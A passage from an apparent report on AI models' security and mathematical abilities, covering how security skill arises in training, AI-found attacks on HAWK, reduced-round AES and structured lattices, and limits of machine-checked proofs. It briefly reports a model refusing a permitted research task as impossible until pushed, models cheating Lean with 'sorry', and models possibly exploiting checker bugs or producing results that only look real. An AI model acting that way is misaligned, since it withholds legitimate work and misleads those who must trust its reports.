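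Both views imply that other companies will catch up, but for different reasons. If Anthropic is right, a company's models will reach the same level in security when they reach the same general level, whether or not the company wants them to. If Millidge is right, other companies mainly need a good set of training tasks, which they can recreate without a model as large as Mythos Preview. He expects models built on existing open ones to reach similar levels within a year. The speed of catching up alone won't settle the dispute. A generally mediocre model that is excellent at exploits would be better evidence for Millidge's view, and a generally excellent model that is also excellent at exploits without security training would be better evidence for Anthropic's.

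### What has happened since April

Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 in general but about equal in security skill, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to limit that skill. This suggests that a laboratory can, to some extent, improve a model's general ability without improving its security skill, at least over one modest upgrade. It doesn't show how much security skill the model would have gained without those experiments.

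Claude Opus 5, released in July, is the most informative case. Anthropic says it was "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and thinks any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvements. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld security training, as it had with Opus 4.8, and that the model still improved at security.

In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Claude Mythos 5 found them 80% of the time. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Finding flaws seems to come with general ability, as Anthropic said, but exploiting them seems to require more than that.

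That something could be direct security training, as Millidge suspected. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes the model's weakness at chaining exploits partly to the training it missed. It could also be size, since he says the Mythos models have a "big model" quality that Opus 5 lacks. Anthropic chose to withhold security training from some models, so it presumably thinks such training works, but that doesn't show how it trained Mythos Preview months earlier.

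Comparisons involving the Mythos models fit either account. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. The larger gap was therefore between the two product lines, which may differ in both size and training. By September, though, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards had overtaken Mythos 5.1 on the two security tests that Anthropic published for both. That result supports Millidge unless Anthropic also withheld security training from Opus 5.5, in which case general progress made up for the missing practice within a few months.

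GPT-5.5 also rose well above AISI's earlier trend for security, so whatever Anthropic did was not unique to it. Millidge's prediction about open models runs until April 2027. Estimates put GLM 5.2 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, well short of Mythos Preview, particularly at exploits. *VulnLLM-R* supports Millidge's broader point that a small model can do surprisingly well with the right training, but its evidence covers only detecting flaws.

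All of this bears on whether general improvement produces security skill. None of it shows how much of that improvement came from mathematics.

### The experiment that would decide it

A laboratory could answer both questions with four training runs from the same starting model. The first would include mathematics, security, ordinary coding and whatever else the laboratory normally uses. The second would leave out mathematics, the third would leave out security, and the fourth would leave out both. The results might look like this, with invented success rates at writing exploits:

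| | With security training | Without security training |
|---|---|---|
| With mathematics | 40% | 22% |
| Without mathematics | 37% | 18% |

In this example, mathematics training adds 3 points when the model also trains on security and 4 when it doesn't, while security training adds 18 or 19. Millidge would be mostly right, though mathematics would still help a little with security work. If the top two figures were nearly equal, Anthropic's account would look much better. If the mathematics row were far above the other in both columns, a laboratory that wanted a harmless model would have to worry about its mathematics training too.

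The runs would need to be the same length, so other training would have to replace the removed material. Given *Where and What to Reward?*, a shorter run would be a poor comparison, because less practice of any kind could lower the scores. Chat requests would be a reasonable replacement. *GlyphBench* (2026) shows how to match the other training settings. Its mathematics and code runs start from the same copy of Qwen3.5-4B and use the same learning rate, number of attempts per problem and batch size.

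The researchers would also have to search the coding data for security tasks that aren't labelled as such, such as repairing a buffer overflow. Otherwise the runs "without security" would still include some security training, and the experiment would repeat the ambiguity in Anthropic's statement. Ideally, one more run would replace the usual mathematics problems with Lean proofs, since the existing experiments mostly reward final answers rather than proofs.

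A small effect would be easy to miss. *CTF-Dojo* and *Cyber-Zero* both use three sets of contest challenges, with 323 usable tasks in total. If two models each solve about 30% of them in one attempt, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is roughly 7 percentage points either way, as large as the programming gain that Chen and colleagues found. Comparing the models task by task and allowing many attempts would narrow that margin. Repeating each run from different random starting points, as the counterexample study did four times, would also help.

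A small version of the experiment would need little computing power. Each training run in *Where and What to Reward?* took 20 to 27 hours on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent. The main obstacle is that small models may fail at every serious exploit, whatever they trained on, so all four cells would score close to zero. A test that gives credit for partial progress, as ExploitBench does with its 16 separate capabilities, would help. Even so, an effect in a model with 8 billion parameters might be larger, smaller or absent in one the size of Mythos Preview.

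The experiment would also leave in place the mathematics and security writing from the model's first stage of training. Removing it would mean filtering a vast body of text and training a new model from scratch, which would cost far more. But the later stage is the easiest for a laboratory to change. Anthropic could get a useful answer about Opus 5 by returning to the copy it had before reinforcement learning and repeating that training with the omitted security tasks added and everything else the same.

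## Can mathematical ability break encryption?

In cryptography a theorem can itself be an attack, so mathematical skill applies directly to security work. Encryption and digital signatures rely on problems that mathematicians believe are too hard to solve. A proof that one of these problems is easier than they thought is a vulnerability in every system that relies on it. Language models found several such results in 2026. None lets anyone read today's encrypted messages, but one has very probably ended a proposed signature standard's chances of adoption, and another has made cryptographers less sure of the mathematics behind two standards already in use.

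### Faulty code and faulty mathematics

Encryption can also fail because of programming mistakes. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found errors in libraries for TLS (which protects web connections), AES-GCM (a common way to encrypt data and detect tampering) and SSH (used to log in to remote machines). Like the lost carry in OpenSSL described earlier, these are ordinary software flaws that an update can fix.

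If an encryption method itself is weak, every program that uses it has the same weakness, even if the code is correct. The only repair is to use larger keys or a different method, and both ends of every connection have to adopt the change. A model's mathematical ability could therefore do the most lasting damage in cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

### Lattices

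Most of the 2026 results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points. A vector is an arrow, written as its distance across and its distance up. If you add and subtract the vectors (5, 1) and (16, 7) as many times as you like, the points you can reach form a lattice, and the two vectors are a basis for it.

The same lattice has other bases. Subtracting (5, 1) three times from (16, 7) leaves (1, 4), so (5, 1) and (1, 4) generate the same points. Subtracting (1, 4) from (5, 1) then gives (4, −3), which is slightly shorter than (5, 1). No further step shortens either vector. The basis is now (1, 4) and (4, −3), and (1, 4) is the shortest vector in the lattice.

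A receiver can use short vectors to remove noise from a message. Suppose a sender represents a message by the lattice point (6, 5), adds a little noise, and sends (7, 4). The receiver, who knows the short basis, finds that (7, 4) is about 1.95 times (1, 4) plus 1.26 times (4, −3). Rounding these to 2 and 1 gives (6, 5), the right answer. Someone who knows only the original basis finds that (7, 4) is about −0.79 times (5, 1) plus 0.68 times (16, 7). Rounding these to −1 and 1 gives (11, 6), which is wrong.

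An eavesdropper could easily find the short basis here with two subtractions. With 512 vectors in 512 dimensions, there are 3⁵¹², or about 10²⁴⁴, ways to combine them, even if each vector can only be added once, subtracted once or left out. There are much better methods than trying them all, but the computation required by the best known general methods still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

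The two American standards at issue are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. An attacker sees many equations in the same unknown whole numbers, but each equation is slightly wrong. School algebra could solve the equations if they were exact, but the errors turn the task into finding the nearest lattice point, as in the example.

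Both standards also use *structured* lattices, in which one row of numbers determines a whole block. Each later row shifts the previous one a place to the right and changes the sign of the number that wraps round. In a block of width four, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) is followed by (−4, 1, 2, 3), then (−3, −4, 1, 2) and (−2, −3, −4, 1). ML-KEM's blocks are 256 wide, so 256 numbers describe a block that would otherwise need 65,536. The width of a block is the *degree*, n, and the number of blocks side by side is the *rank*, k. An LWE problem with this structure is called Ring-LWE if it has a single block and Module-LWE if it has several.

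The structure keeps keys small and computation fast. Even so, agreeing on a key with the middle size of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 bytes for a modern elliptic-curve method, according to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025). Unstructured lattices need even more. Cryptographers accepted the risk that a regular pattern might help an attacker, and they were still arguing about it shortly before the new results. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes a June defence of ML-KEM, which held that no known attack used the module structure to outperform general methods at the sizes in use.

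### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and to be more efficient than its rivals. It was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that NIST advanced in May 2026 to the third round of its search for additional signature standards, according to The Hacker News (2026).

HAWK's private key is a set of short, nearly perpendicular vectors. Its public key contains only their inner products, which give the length of each vector and the angle between each pair. For (1, 4) and (5, 1), the inner products are 1×1 + 4×4 = 17, 5×5 + 1×1 = 26 and 1×5 + 4×1 = 9. Working backwards from these numbers to the vectors is easy in two dimensions, because 17 is the sum of two squares in only one way, 1 + 16. HAWK relies on recovering the vectors being very hard in many dimensions.

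Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in more than two years of review. The symmetry makes the search for the private key much smaller. Cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. A scheme with b bits of security takes about 2ᵇ steps to break, so halving b reduces the work to its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴.

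The attack still takes exponential time, and larger keys would restore the lost security. But larger keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the reason for having it. Green thinks HAWK is now very unlikely to become a standard. No deployed system used it, so nobody's data was at risk.

The attack almost certainly works, since anyone can check it by running it. HAWK's designers had published a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, as a target for cryptanalysts, and the attack recovers its keys in a few hours.

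The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the search took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. Several agents worked together, and one of them dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. By Anthropic's own account, the researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly managed the project.

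Green points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already knew. This worries him more than a brilliant new idea would have. A model that can try every known tool on every proposed scheme could find many such attacks on schemes that too few people have examined.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic announced a second attack at the same time, on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher in the world. AES scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes by repeating a series of steps, called a round, with a secret key. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and Mythos Preview's attack works on a version shortened to seven. Cryptanalysts practise on shortened versions because the full cipher has withstood every serious attempt to break it since it became a standard in 2001.

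Attacks like this guess part of the key and then look for a pattern in the encrypted data that should appear only if the guess is right. Mythos Preview devised a new pattern, which Anthropic calls the "Möbius Bridge", that makes one of the guesses unnecessary. The Decoder reports that this improves on the best earlier attacks by a factor of 200 to 800. If that guess was one byte of the key, it had 256 possible values, so dropping it would explain an improvement of about that size.

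Green nevertheless calls this a modest advance on an attack from 2013, and both descriptions are fair. A factor of 200 to 800 lowers the exponent by only about eight to ten, and the attack still needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. The victim must also encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing under the same key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion blocks a second.

The researchers had to push the model to look for the attack. It first refused, on the grounds that further improvement was impossible, and suggested changing the target. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' replies, in which they mostly insisted that it find something worth publishing. The model then worked for three days with only three more substantive instructions. Its work again cost about $100,000, five times as much as the search that found the OpenBSD flaw.

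Afterwards, researchers who were not cryptographers spent several hundred hours checking the result. Unlike the HAWK attack, this one can't be confirmed by running it. Green notes that it is therefore unclear how much faster it would be in practice. He sees checking as the new bottleneck, because models are good at producing real results and even better at producing ones that only look real.

Green expects ciphers like AES to resist attack better than public-key methods, which let strangers agree on a key or check a signature. Designers can make a cipher as messy as they like, but a public-key method needs a mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo without a secret shortcut. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, all with a good deal of structure, and too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks.

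### The quantum attack on structured lattices

The main paper of 30 November is about this kind of structure. It presents an algorithm for a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer. Anthropic says it found the results using unreleased Claude models. WSOC-TV reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who saw the results before publication, said the main one "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude".

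The algorithm solves certain problems on structured lattices of small rank, including versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in *quasi-polynomial* time. For a fixed rank, the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is faster than polynomial growth, such as n³, but far slower than exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 1,024, n³ is about 10⁹, n raised to log₂ n is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

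Just before the papers appeared, Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that if the result was correct, nobody could go on treating Ring-LWE and Module-LWE as hard for quantum computers. He recalled that when NIST chose its standards, he asked why it didn't accept larger keys in return for lattices with less structure, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

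After the main paper came out, he added that the cost also rises exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, an important qualification that *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces. The result's importance for encryption could therefore depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the effect of the rank.

Anthropic also published a version of the main claims in Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. This is valuable because the attack can't be tested directly. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits said such findings are hard to verify when the machines they are meant for don't exist, according to Free Press Journal. If the formal statements are right, the Lean proof shows how the running time grows, but not how much computation the attack needs at a particular key size.

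### Why it doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA

A new algorithm can be faster than older ones on very large problems but much slower on all problems of the sizes used in practice. In an invented example, the older attacks take 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²).

| Degree n | Older attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
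| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

In this example, the new attack is hopeless at a degree of 256 and far better at 65,536. Standardised schemes are at the low end of this range, with degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Ryan adds that Anthropic, in its paper, calls its attacks impractical for ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

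The most careful public estimate of the computation the attack needs comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. Anthropic had shared the results with several of them on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs.

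News reports garbled this number. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says the attack needs a quantum computer with at least "21000" qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and that such a machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. A machine with 21,000 qubits would need far fewer atoms, so the figure is almost certainly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with the superscript lost. That number has 302 digits, which matches the figure in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

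NPR also made the more serious mistake of writing qubits where CIRG wrote operations. Operations measure how much work the machine does, while qubits measure its size. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* says the attack would take billions of reliable qubits. Today's machines have at most a few thousand unreliable ones, but billions is still far fewer than the number of atoms in the universe. The running time is the worse obstacle. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

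The attack would also take longer against the stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which keep n at 256 and raise the rank, k. CIRG gives the running time as n to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If the polynomial were k², for example, going from a rank of 2 in the smallest ML-KEM to 4 in the largest would quadruple the exponent. FN-DSA, a third standard still in preparation, grows by raising n instead, but only from 512 to 1,024.

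CIRG expects improvements in the near future, and Aaronson points out that researchers very often reduce the computation such attacks need. But ordinary tuning wouldn't be enough to threaten the standards. The smallest ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, so the exponent would have to fall from over 1,000 to somewhere near 128, and making the attack a million times faster would lower it by only about 20. A real threat would require a substantially better way of using the structure. Anthropic says it tried to extend its method into a practical threat and couldn't, though how reassuring that is depends on how hard the company tried.

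The June defence of ML-KEM is still literally true, since the new attack does worse than general methods at the parameter sizes in use. But the defence also relied on a theorem that breaking typical cases of Module-LWE is at least as hard as solving the hardest cases of a lattice problem. That theorem gives less assurance if a quantum computer can solve even the hardest cases in quasi-polynomial time.

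### Results that support encryption, and two more attacks

The other three papers of 30 November mostly support encryption based on *unstructured* lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another and refine estimates of how well existing methods work. Links between problems can reassure cryptographers, because a scheme is probably safe if an efficient way to break it would also solve a famous problem that no one has solved in decades of trying.

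Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence for the unstructured schemes. This work shows that mathematical ability can strengthen encryption as well as weaken it.

Like Anthropic's model, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol has worked on these problems. In July, it found the quantum algorithm described in *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), in conversation with a researcher who then checked and simplified it. The result is not an attack on unstructured lattices, although suitable forms of the vector dihedral coset problem are equivalent to LWE. The algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of clean quantum states, and the known way of getting them from LWE supplies only a polynomial number. With n at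 1,024, the algorithm could need 10³⁰ states when that method supplies only 10⁹. An attack would require either an algorithm that needs fewer states or a way to produce more.

A general theorem about computation has also led to attacks. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely held conjecture that no program can solve certain SAT problems, the true-or-false puzzles described earlier, in much less than exponential time. In a note to its assessment, CIRG says that OpenAI had refuted the hypothesis and that this had led to attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, in only slightly less than exponential time. Such results make it hard to separate mathematics from security, because they can lead to attacks even if nobody set out to attack encryption. CIRG doesn't suggest that these attacks endanger real keys.

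### RSA and the rumour

In late November a rumour spread that AI had broken RSA, an older public-key method that still protects much of the internet. The rumour grew out of hints from Aaronson, who wrote on Friday 27 November of a coming breakthrough that would not endanger any deployed system, and from an Anthropic engineer, who posted a link to CIRG's website on Sunday. At the time, the website promised only a "forthcoming statement". According to Thoughtworks, Elon Musk helped spread the speculation.

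The rumour got the mathematics wrong. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two primes whose product is a given large number. The lattice papers are about the methods meant to replace RSA, and they contain nothing about factoring. The attack they describe also requires a quantum computer that doesn't exist and applies to key sizes nobody uses, so it couldn't have exposed anyone's bank account or messages.

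There had been real news about RSA in September, when an 896-bit number was factored. This took a great deal of computing but introduced no faster method, so it doesn't change what is known about how hard factoring is. RSA keys in use today usually have at least 2,048 bits. By the standard formula for the best known method on ordinary computers, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

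Someone who believed the rumour that the new encryption was broken might also make the mistake of putting off adopting it and staying with RSA. A quantum computer could break RSA with a method known since the 1990s, and CIRG says this would take far fewer quantum resources than the new attack on lattices. RSA would therefore be useless long before any machine could run the lattice attack.

### What the experts recommend

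None of the experts quoted here thinks the results endanger current systems. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". He also wants companies to keep attacking encryption with their best models, because only such attacks would give people a reason to trust it.

Aaronson agrees with Vaikuntanathan that there is no immediate danger, but he is more worried about what the attack may lead to, given how fast AI is now producing new mathematics. He told NPR that cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility". The HAWK attack lends his concern some support, because two years of expert review turned out to be poor evidence that the scheme was safe. But HAWK was a new scheme, and lattice problems in general have been studied far more.

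Future attacks matter now because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them decades later. ML-KEM is already part of most web browsers and servers, as well as Signal and iMessage. Signatures are less urgent, since a forger needs a working attack at the time of the forgery.

CIRG recommends continuing to replace RSA and similar methods, and choosing the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so an attacker must break both. Aaronson cites current hybrids as one reason the lattice result is no emergency. CIRG also wants systems that can change methods quickly, and more standards to choose from. One existing alternative is SLH-DSA, a signature standard based on hash functions. The lattice attack does not affect it, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave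 digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*.

Ryan tells organisations that already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a greater risk than the attack. Organisations still using older methods have more reason to hurry. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that by 3 December the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were urging a fast move to the new encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable, which requires high-priority systems to move by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

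CIRG also asks AI laboratories to publish which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they put into each. A scheme that has survived a serious attack by the strongest models deserves more trust than one they have never been used to attack, but outsiders can't tell the two apart unless the laboratories publish this information.

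## Can machine-checked proofs protect software?

People trust an encryption method mainly because years of attacks on it have failed. Ordinary software can sometimes have a stronger assurance, a proof that it follows certain rules on every possible input. Until recently, such proofs took so much expert labour that very few programs had one. Since 2025, language models have made them much less work to produce, but a proof still gives no assurance about anything it doesn't cover.

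### Specification, program, proof, checker

Formal verification starts with a specification, a statement of what the program must do. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the specification might require that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it, and that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

A simple sorting program sets aside the first number in the list, sorts the rest the same way, and then puts the first number back after all the smaller ones. It returns an empty list unchanged.

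The proof has to show that this works for lists of every length. An empty list is already sorted. Suppose the function correctly sorts any list of n numbers. Given n + 1 numbers, it sets one aside and sorts the other n, which it does correctly by assumption. It then puts the number it set aside after the smaller ones and before the rest, so the result is in order and contains every number. The function therefore works for n + 1 numbers, and so for every length.

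Finally, a checker such as Lean's kernel goes through a formal version of this argument.

If the author forgets the second condition, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list is sorted, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. Even the full specification sets no limit on running time. Sorting a million numbers this way can take about 500 billion comparisons, so an attacker could tie up a server with one long list.

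Verification tools differ in how much of the proof someone must write. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the author writes the conditions next to the code, and the tool passes the resulting formulas to an SMT solver. The solver often needs hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person or a model usually supplies much more of the proof.

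### What proofs cost when people wrote them

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. It has about 8,700 lines of C. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying it took approximately 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The first version of CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it translates C programs correctly, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) gives six person-years and 100,000 lines for CompCert, eight times the length of the compiler itself, so it probably counts later work.

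Estimates of the effort and cost of seL4 also vary. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 25 person-years when it includes design, documentation and new tools, and thinks it could repeat the job in under ten. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), also from the seL4 team, puts the cost at less than $400 per line of code, or at most about $3.5 million in total, excluding one-off tools. A similar kernel without a proof had cost a half to a third as much per line. But traditional certification to a high security level, at the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, would have cost $8.7 million and, in the team's view, provided less assurance.

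seL4 has about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, while some later projects report ratios of 5 or 10 to 1. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) objects to reading such figures as progress. A project that proves less, or proves it about simpler code, will naturally need fewer lines.

Proofs also need upkeep. A developer of seL4 explains that changing something central can invalidate much of the proof. The team tries to choose changes that fit the existing design, and some experimental features stay unverified for a long time.

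### What language models have changed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest benchmark for writing verified programs. A model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. It usually gets five attempts and sees the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
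|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The Lean result is surprisingly low, given how well models were already proving mathematics in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that training had concentrated on mathematical theorems rather than programs. If so, skill at proving theorems didn't fully carry over to proofs about code, even in the same language. The rates also depend on the tools, because Dafny's solver does much of the proving itself, while proofs in Verus must account for details such as arithmetic overflow.

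DafnyBench is an older test in which the program already exists and the model only has to get it verified. The best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. Bursuc and colleagues also report 96%, but that figure counts every task that any of several models solved, so it isn't comparable with the 68%.

These nine models from 2025 are now more than a year old. Together they solved 8% of the Lean tasks taken from CLEVER. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has since come close to solving all of CLEVER with feedback from the compiler.

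Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and large systems are much harder. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that on seL4 and a verified file system called FSCQ, models often prove less than 30% of the mid-level lemmas. Some published results are out of date. For example, the 38% on FSCQ cited in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) came from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents could replace specialised proof systems and get better results. But *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) points out that a large program can fail to verify even when all the necessary mathematical facts are available, because the separate claims interact and overwhelm the solver.

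*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes proving one step of the CertiCoq compiler correct. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a similar step. With that proof as a template, Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 7,800 lines of Rocq in roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the model in ordinary language but wrote none of the proof. The model also discovered that the earlier technique for programs that run forever doesn't work for this step, and proved it with a counterexample. The finished theorem covers only programs that stop.

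In the second project, according to an overview from Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker prevents conflicting uses of the same data. The verification took 27 working days and 39,000 lines, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Neither project is a controlled comparison, since the first had a template and the second relies on an estimate.

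The autumn's results were far bigger. A Google DeepMind team used agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon to verify libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first defined in Lean how an Arm processor's instructions, registers and memory behave. They then wrote specifications for the cryptography, which led to 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines show that the library's machine instructions meet the specifications. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

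Because the proof covers the compiled library, a mistake in the compiler can't undermine it. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, also worked on compiled code when they proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs are about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof in total. But security properties are only part of what a program must get right, so a library that never touches the wrong memory can still give a wrong answer.

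### Flaws outside the proof

The Lean version of the zlib compression library shows what a proof can leave out. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data below a certain size and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged. The real program does compress data and passed zlib's tests, so the gap is in the theorem, not the program. The theorem also covers only files that the program compressed itself, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

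In the kirancodes.me test mentioned earlier, a Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't know the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but it did find two flaws in code the proofs didn't cover.

One flaw was in the code that unpacks ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file lists the size of its contents, and the code used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file with a listed content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

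The other was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into that space. Every Lean program that stores bytes this way depends on the same code, whatever theorems its authors have proved.

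Researchers who tested the CompCert compiler with a tool called Csmith similarly found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation steps.

The clean result for the Lean version of zlib is partly due to the language. Lean normally prevents a program from reading outside an array even if nobody has proved a theorem about the program, so searching for memory errors was a fairly easy test. By contrast, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that a single day's work on the original C version led to multiple findings, which the security firm was still disclosing privately. The two tests used different models and methods, so they can't show how much safer the Lean version is.

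### Wrong specifications and faulty checkers

Bad specifications are common, at least in benchmarks. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In those cases, the models had solved a valid problem but not the intended one. Models can also cheat, for instance by writing `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without a proof. The researchers' script rejected such tricks.

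As proofs become easier to produce, specifications matter more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Claude Code asked Opus 5.5 to describe one of Anthropic's own programs in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show the program is correct. The proofs were about the model's description of the program, and a description can leave out the part that fails. Writing the program itself in Lean, as with zlib, avoids this problem. Proofs about the compiled code still rely on a description, but only of the processor.

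A faulty checker would be more alarming because it could cast doubt on every proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bogus proof was tiny, while Anthropic's real proof has 13 million lines. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

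Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that despite such bugs, a Lean check is evidence that a paper is right, though not a guarantee. For proofs that an AI wrote, this holds only if somebody runs further tests, since a model trained against a checker may have learned to exploit the checker's bugs.

Running a proof through several kernels, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, is a good defence against a bug in any one of them. Programmers wrote the kernels in different languages, so two are unlikely to share a bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But all of them would still accept a correct proof of the wrong specification.

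### Repairing flaws without a proof

Most automatic repair relies on tests. DARPA followed its earlier contest for flaw-finding machines with the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams could also use language models. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in C and Java. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, mostly new ones modelled on old vulnerabilities so that a language model couldn't recall the answer. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the systems worked.

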